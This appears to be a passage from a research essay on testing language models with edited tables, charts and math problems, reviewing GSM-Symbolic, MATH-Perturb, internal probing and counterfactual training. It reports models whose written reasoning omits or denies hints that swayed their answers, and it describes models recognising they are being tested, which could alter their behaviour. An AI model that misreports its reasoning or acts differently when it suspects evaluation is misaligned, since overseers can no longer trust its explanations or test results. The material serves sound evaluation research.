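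The tester should ask the two questions in separate conversations. If the aim is to learn what the model believed beforehand, the second conversation must not include the table. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) acknowledges that its own method has this problem, because it asks for the model's prior answer after the document is visible.

### Letting the model report a suspected alteration

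A cautious model that is allowed to abstain can do so instead of repeating its verdict, but its reason for abstaining may be unclear. Under the "Verify" prompt, models had to give the same reply whether the passage was insufficient or unreliable. They also abstained when the evidence was good. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell from 92% to 63%, almost entirely because it declined to answer.

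It is better to keep the verdict and add a separate field for suspected mistakes. A good response to the edited table would be "refuted", with a note that the heights of Everest and K2 appear to be swapped. The tester can then score the verdict as usual and check whether the note identifies the right cells. Asking only "did you notice an alteration?" is less useful, because models tend to answer yes to such questions, as Cetoli (2026) points out in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*. Unedited tables need the same field so that the tester can measure false alarms.

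Models often fail to mention a conflict on their own. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models documents that contradicted facts the models had reliably gotten right. In a multiple-choice test, only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Those that did were much more likely to keep the correct answer. Gemini and two open models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the answer shown to the user, so a tester who reads only the answer would underestimate how often they detected the conflict.

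In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues embedded the documents in realistic tasks. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Clean chart edits, such as legend swaps, are likely to be highly plausible, so a model can suspect one only if it already knows the data.

Models can also be suspicious without good reason. Gemini 3 refused to believe that the year was 2025 and dismissed genuine news articles as fabricated, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Zahraei and colleagues measured a similar problem when they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason before summarizing documents. It often treated the documents as parody or thought experiments, and it faithfully summarized only 10% of those that conflicted with its beliefs and 42% of those that agreed with them.

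### Recognizing a test

A model may also suspect that the whole item is a test. In 2024, testers asked Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to find a sentence about pizza toppings that they had hidden among unrelated documents. It quoted the sentence and added that someone might have inserted it "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention", as VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude 3 knew when researchers were testing it* reports. A good response to an edited chart would likewise answer from the evidence and report the suspicion.

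Newer models are fairly good at recognizing tests when someone asks them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like 76% of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89% of the time. The newest model from each of the three main companies did best. These figures don't show how often models think about being tested when nobody raises the subject.

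Recognizing a test could raise the follow rate. A model that suspects a deliberate edit may infer that the tester wants a verdict on the table as printed, even if it would trust its memory over a similar misprint in real use. It is unclear how often this happens. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites one 2026 study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and another which found that recognizing a test and acting on it are separate abilities. A tester can check for an effect on edited tables by presenting the same items, with the same question about what the table shows, once as a labeled benchmark and once as an ordinary request to review a paper, then comparing the follow rates.

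## What a changed verdict shows about reasoning

Suppose a model usually changes its verdict when a tester swaps the names A and B, and usually keeps it after a matched edit that preserves the correct answer. If reruns without edits can't explain the difference, then the pairing of names and scores affected the model's answers. The result doesn't show whether the model compared the two scores or used a simpler rule that gives the same verdicts on these tables.

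One such rule is "answer 'supported' if the first name in the claim has the largest number". In the three-row table (A 71, B 64, C 58), this rule gives the correct verdict on "A scores higher than B" and on "B scores higher than A". It is still correct on both claims after the tester swaps the two names or the two whole rows. Its follow rate and stability rate are both 100%, yet it never uses the second name in the claim. For "B scores higher than C", which is true because 64 is more than 58, the rule wrongly answers "refuted" because B doesn't have the largest number.

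A model could learn a rule like this from scientific papers. If most comparisons in its training data name the best method first, the rule is nearly always correct on that data.

### Edits that expose simple rules

Testing every pair of methods is not enough. A rule that compares only the first digits of two scores gets all the pairs in this table right, since 7 is more than 6 and 6 is more than 5. To expose it, the tester can lower A's score in steps until it is below B's 64. For the claim "A scores higher than B", the verdicts are:

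| A's score | Correct verdict | Largest-number rule | First-digit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | supported | supported | supported |
| 69 | supported | supported | can't tell |
| 65 | supported | supported | can't tell |
| 63 | refuted | refuted | can't tell |
| 59 | refuted | refuted | refuted |

The first-digit rule gives wrong verdicts near the point where the values cross, and a single large edit would skip that range. The largest-number rule changes its verdict at the right point, so small steps don't expose it. The tester still needs the claim about B and C to do that.

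In a chart, the point where the verdict changes also gives some information about what causes errors. A model that reads bars imprecisely but without bias should change its verdict gradually around 64. If it keeps answering "supported" until A's bar is down to about 58, its verdicts are biased toward A by about six points. Repeating the steps with invented names would show whether A's name causes the bias.

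In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) edited 100 grade-school math problems, applying each kind of edit at five levels of severity. Most of these edits preserved the answer. For each kind, Golsefid recorded the level at which a model's accuracy first fell below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. When the edits added irrelevant sentences, GPT-4o-mini fell below this threshold at the mildest level, while o4-mini stayed above it at all five. A tester could vary the severity of the controls for a table in the same way, for example by adding more and more rows that the claim doesn't mention.

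Claims that depend on several cells rule out more shortcuts. "A's lead over B is larger than B's lead over C" depends on all three scores:

| Edit | A's lead over B | B's lead over C | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 | supported |
| Lower A to 69 | 5 | 6 | refuted |
| Raise B to 65 | 6 | 7 | refuted |
| Lower C to 56 | 7 | 8 | refuted |
| Add 5 to every score | 7 | 6 | supported |

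The ranking is the same in all five versions, so a model that uses only the ranking gives the same verdict every time. A model that ignores one of the three scores misses at least one of the edits. The last edit is a control that changes every number but not the answer. Gupta and colleagues tested ordinary claims by deleting rows one at a time, and found that most of their model's correct verdicts did not depend on all the relevant rows.

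When each item is edited in several ways, an average can hide a rule that fails on just one kind of edit. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses a stricter standard for math problems that a model always solves in their original form. It calls the model's success on a problem robust only if accuracy falls by no more than 10 points under the most damaging kind of rewriting, and "spurious" if it falls by 25 points or more.

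No finite set of edits can exclude every rule a model might be using to reach its verdicts. But each new kind of claim or edit excludes some, and the remaining rules have to do more of what a careful reader does. A rule that chose the right cells for any claim and compared them correctly would amount to reading the table, however the model implemented it.

### Whether the stated reasons mention the edit

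The tester can also ask the model to explain its verdict. After the name swap, "refuted, because A has 64 and B has 71" cites the edited values, while "refuted, because A is the weaker method" cites no values. A model might also answer "refuted" but give A's score as 71, which contradicts the verdict. The follow rate counts all three answers as successes, so the reasons for correct verdicts are worth checking as well as the reasons for wrong ones.

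An explanation that cites the right values is good evidence that the model read them. It is weaker evidence that those values determined the verdict, because the reasons in a model's explanation can differ from what produced its answer. A tester can check for this by changing something that should not matter, such as which row is in bold. If the verdict changes and the explanation mentions only the scores, the explanation omits a cause of the verdict.

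Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this kind of omission in 2023. As *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts, text suggesting a particular answer considerably shifted the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention it. Later work found the same problem in reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Some wrote that they had seen no hint in the question, although the hint had demonstrably affected their answers.

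An omission doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a model might look at B's row first because it is in bold type, then compare the two scores exactly as it describes. Its verdict would then be the same without the bold type. If removing the bold type changes the verdict while the scores stay the same, the comparison of scores can't be the full explanation.

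Researchers can also edit the reasoning itself. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) describes studies in which errors inserted into a model's chain of reasoning could disrupt it. In a table test, the tester could stop the model after it writes that A has 64, change this to 74, and let it continue. If the model then accepts the claim that A scores higher than B, which has 71, its verdict depends on the value it wrote down. If it still answers "refuted", the result is ambiguous, because the model may have checked the table again or may never have relied on what it wrote.

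### GSM-Symbolic

Researchers have long disputed the opposite inference, that a wrong answer to an edited math problem shows a lack of reasoning. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The solution steps stayed the same, so a model that had worked them out should do about as well on the new versions.

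The researchers also made a harder set, GSM-NoOp, by adding to each problem a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The scores of some of the 25 models, in percent, were:

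| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 18.6 |

Changing only the names hurt the models' performance less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to replicate steps from their training data.

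Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that chance could explain most of the declines on the new names and numbers. A score of 87 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 92%, which just includes Gemma2-9b-it's 79.1% on the new versions. When they tested each of the 25 models separately, only three did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Taken together, the models gave weak evidence of a general decline.

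Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that most of the declines were significant, but their test treated the score on the original 100 problems as exact. They have since acknowledged that the declines are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues.

The same objection applies to the variation between sets of new problems, which Mirzadeh and colleagues found noteworthy. Gemma2-9b's scores on the 50 sets differed by up to about 12 points, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If a model had a 79% chance of solving each of 100 independent problems, its scores would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the variation is not a sign of unusual fragility.

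The new numbers were also larger. In one template, the original problem had 62 toys, but the new versions had between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that, on this template, smaller numbers would raise Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing all the arithmetic correctly from 82.1% to 86.6%. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall decline of 5.9 points. For Llama-3-8B, the estimated difference was less than 1 point.

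In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and confirmed that the new problems had larger numbers. Because they had the answer to every question, they could match each new version with its original. Eight of the 20 models changed significantly, compared with the one expected by chance. Four of these changes were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the size of the numbers.

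The remaining cases seem to have different causes. Phi-2, a small model, no longer showed a decline when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic, so its difficulty was probably with calculation. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than reliance on patterns from training.

A model that sets up a problem correctly but adds wrongly has not made the kind of error that Mirzadeh and colleagues had in mind. With tables, too, a wrong verdict after an edit may come from choosing the wrong cells or from misreading the right ones, and only the first suggests that the model doesn't understand the claim.

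### Were the added details really irrelevant?

Ivanova and colleagues found that the drop on GSM-NoOp was statistically significant for all 25 models. The dispute is about whether the added details were irrelevant. For example, a reader might wonder why a problem mentions that some kiwis are small if their size doesn't affect the count.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original NoOp problems were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting details for 945 problems. Accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked the details and classified only 117 of them as irrelevant. On those 117 problems, the models scored at most 2 points lower with the detail than without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

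One rejected detail gave a different sale price from the previous month, which could leave a reader unsure which price to use. An accepted one mentioned unpaid days off in a month that the question didn't cover. The models handled the accepted kind well, so many of the earlier failures may have been reasonable readings of an unclear problem.

This check is somewhat circular, because a language model may reject the details that confuse language models. Claude Opus also checked the details and accepted about three times as many as GPT-5.5, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. People who had not seen the models' answers would be better judges.

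Ambiguity also doesn't explain every failure in the original study. One problem gave today's prices, mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, and asked for the cost now. The model o1-preview subtracted 10%, apparently because it treated the percentage as a step in the calculation without checking whether the question called for it.

### Problems that need a new method

In GSM-Symbolic, a model can solve every new version with the original method. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether models notice when the original method no longer works. Twelve doctoral students edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set drawn from American high-school competitions, to make two versions of each, both with new answers. The original method still solves the simple version, while the hard version changes little of the text but requires a different method.

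In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three are chosen at random. The probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the first and third presenters must each have sat next to the second. The second presenter must therefore have sat in the middle, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In about three of its ten wrong attempts, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

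| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The two strongest models had no trouble with new numbers, but all 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard versions. Much of this drop may reflect difficulty, because the hard versions were designed to need more advanced skills. The errors are better evidence. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by each of two models and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization, such as applying the old method without checking whether it still worked. These percentages are rough because each is based on only 20 errors.

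Showing models the original problem and its solution helped nearly all of them on the simple versions, as expected. On the hard versions, it corrected some wrong answers but also made some right answers wrong, so most models gained less than 5 points overall.

Changing a table's column heading from "Score" to "Error rate" leaves every number the same but turns "A performs better than B" from true to false, because lower is now better. A model that always changes its verdict correctly when names are swapped may still be picking the larger number regardless of the heading.

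Newer models do better on edited math problems, but the results depend on the edit. *RIDE* (2025), which rewrites competition problems to make them harder, tested 23 models and reports that most of them, including GPT-5, scored lower after the rewrite. On one competition's problems, however, o3-mini scored 77% before and after the rewrite. DeepSeek-V3.1 with extended reasoning fell from 93% to 83%, a difference of only three problems out of 30.

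Golsefid found that rewording problems or adding irrelevant sentences hardly hurt o4-mini, but impossible premises exposed a more striking weakness. When a problem rested on one, o4-mini and two other models pointed this out only 7% to 8% of the time, and otherwise did the arithmetic and gave a number. The prompt asked for a numerical answer, which may have discouraged objections. But with the same prompt, the models declined over 90% of the problems that lacked essential information, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

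### Looking inside the model

Edits to the input show which elements affect the answer. Researchers can examine the model's internal state to learn more about the steps between input and answer. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) did this with pictures of everyday objects in unusual colors or sizes, such as a blue strawberry or a fly larger than a strawberry. They tested three open models with about 7 billion parameters each.

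For each picture, they asked either about the object shown ("What color is this strawberry?") or about such objects in general ("What color are most strawberries?"). The models answered 82% to 94% of the questions about the altered object correctly. But the altered picture also changed many of their answers to the general question, even though it was irrelevant to that question. LLaVA-Next answered 84% of the general color questions correctly with an ordinary picture and only 38% with an altered one. On the general size questions, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 97% to 23%.

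A changed answer can therefore mean that a model follows whatever is in the picture, regardless of the question. A tester who asked only about the object shown would have concluded that these models used the evidence well. In a table test, the equivalent check is to ask the model about a claim that the edit should not affect, either about a different table or the world in general.

The researchers then traced how the answers developed. A model processes its input through a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces the output. *Early decoding* applies the output step to earlier layers, which shows the answer the model would give if it stopped there. When LLaVA-Next was given an altered picture and the general question, the usual color gained probability in the middle and later layers, but the color in the picture overtook it in the final layers. With the question about the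 object shown, the color in the picture was usually ahead by the middle layers and stayed ahead.

So the prior can be active inside a model even when the final answer follows the picture. The follow rate can't show this, because it would count a slight preference for the answer the evidence supports the same as a strong one. When a model repeats its old verdict, early decoding might show whether the new verdict was ever more probable than the old one.

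Golovanevsky and colleagues also changed the models' internal states directly. They gave a model the same altered picture with each of the two questions and recorded the difference between the resulting states. They averaged this difference over many pictures to get a direction, which they could add to the state to push the model's answer toward what the picture showed, or subtract to push it toward the usual fact. Adding it changed 92.5% of color answers and 74.6% of size answers from the usual fact to what the picture showed.

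This method edits the model instead of the evidence, and it has a similar limit. It shows that the direction can control the answer, but not that the model normally relies on it. Neither method shows how a model compares two numbers. To study that, a researcher could replace the model's internal representation of A's score with that of a lower score and check whether the verdict changes when the new score is below B's. Długosz and colleagues recommend internal methods like this for checking their explanations of why models failed on GSM-Symbolic.

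### Training on edited pairs

If a model ignores edits to the evidence, developers can train it on pairs of original and edited evidence. This helps with similar edits, as it did when Schuster and colleagues added VitaminC to a model's training data. But the model may have learned to use evidence in general, or only to handle the kinds of edits it saw in training.

*Counterfactually-augmented data* is the usual name for training data that includes minimally edited copies of the original items, such as the sentence pairs by Kaushik and colleagues. Results from training on it are mixed. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) compared adding edited copies with adding a similar amount of ordinary new data. The edited copies helped models with data from other sources, but no more than the ordinary items did. The gain went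 together with a greater variety of phrases in the training data, which suggests that variety mattered more than the contrast within each pair. The edited copies sometimes made models less robust on items designed to be difficult.

Training on edited pairs can fail to help, possibly because each pair draws the model's attention to whatever the editor changed. If every pair swaps two names in a table, a model can learn to check the names without learning to check the units, the column headings or the size of a difference. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) examines why such training can fail.

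*NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), a study of models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, used machine-made edits that were looser than the usual minimal ones. It reports that training on these edits gave better results on most data from other sources than training on the human edits by Kaushik and colleagues. The human edits worked better only when people had also edited the test items, perhaps because the training and test items were similar. One would expect this if part of the benefit comes from learning a particular style of edit.

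Results with images are more encouraging. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) reports that training on 20,892 machine-made examples improved models' ability to match images with captions, on both the familiar dataset and others. Removing the examples that people had labeled incorrectly made little difference. Removing these faulty pairs should have helped if the gain came from the exact contrast in each pair, although it also reduced the training data.

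Training data can also include controls. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) trained fact-checking models on each claim with its original evidence, with an irrelevant sentence added, and with necessary information removed. Adding the sentence left the label unchanged, while removing information changed it to "not enough information" in two of the three datasets. This mixture keeps a model from learning that any edit changes the answer.

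A tester needs edits that the model has not seen to find out what the training has taught it. For example, a developer could train one model on name swaps and another on the same number of ordinary tables, then test both on changed values, new column headings and flipped graphs. If the first model improves only on name swaps, it has learned to handle that particular edit. If it also does better than the second model on the other edits, and no worse on ordinary tables, it has probably learned to use more of the evidence.
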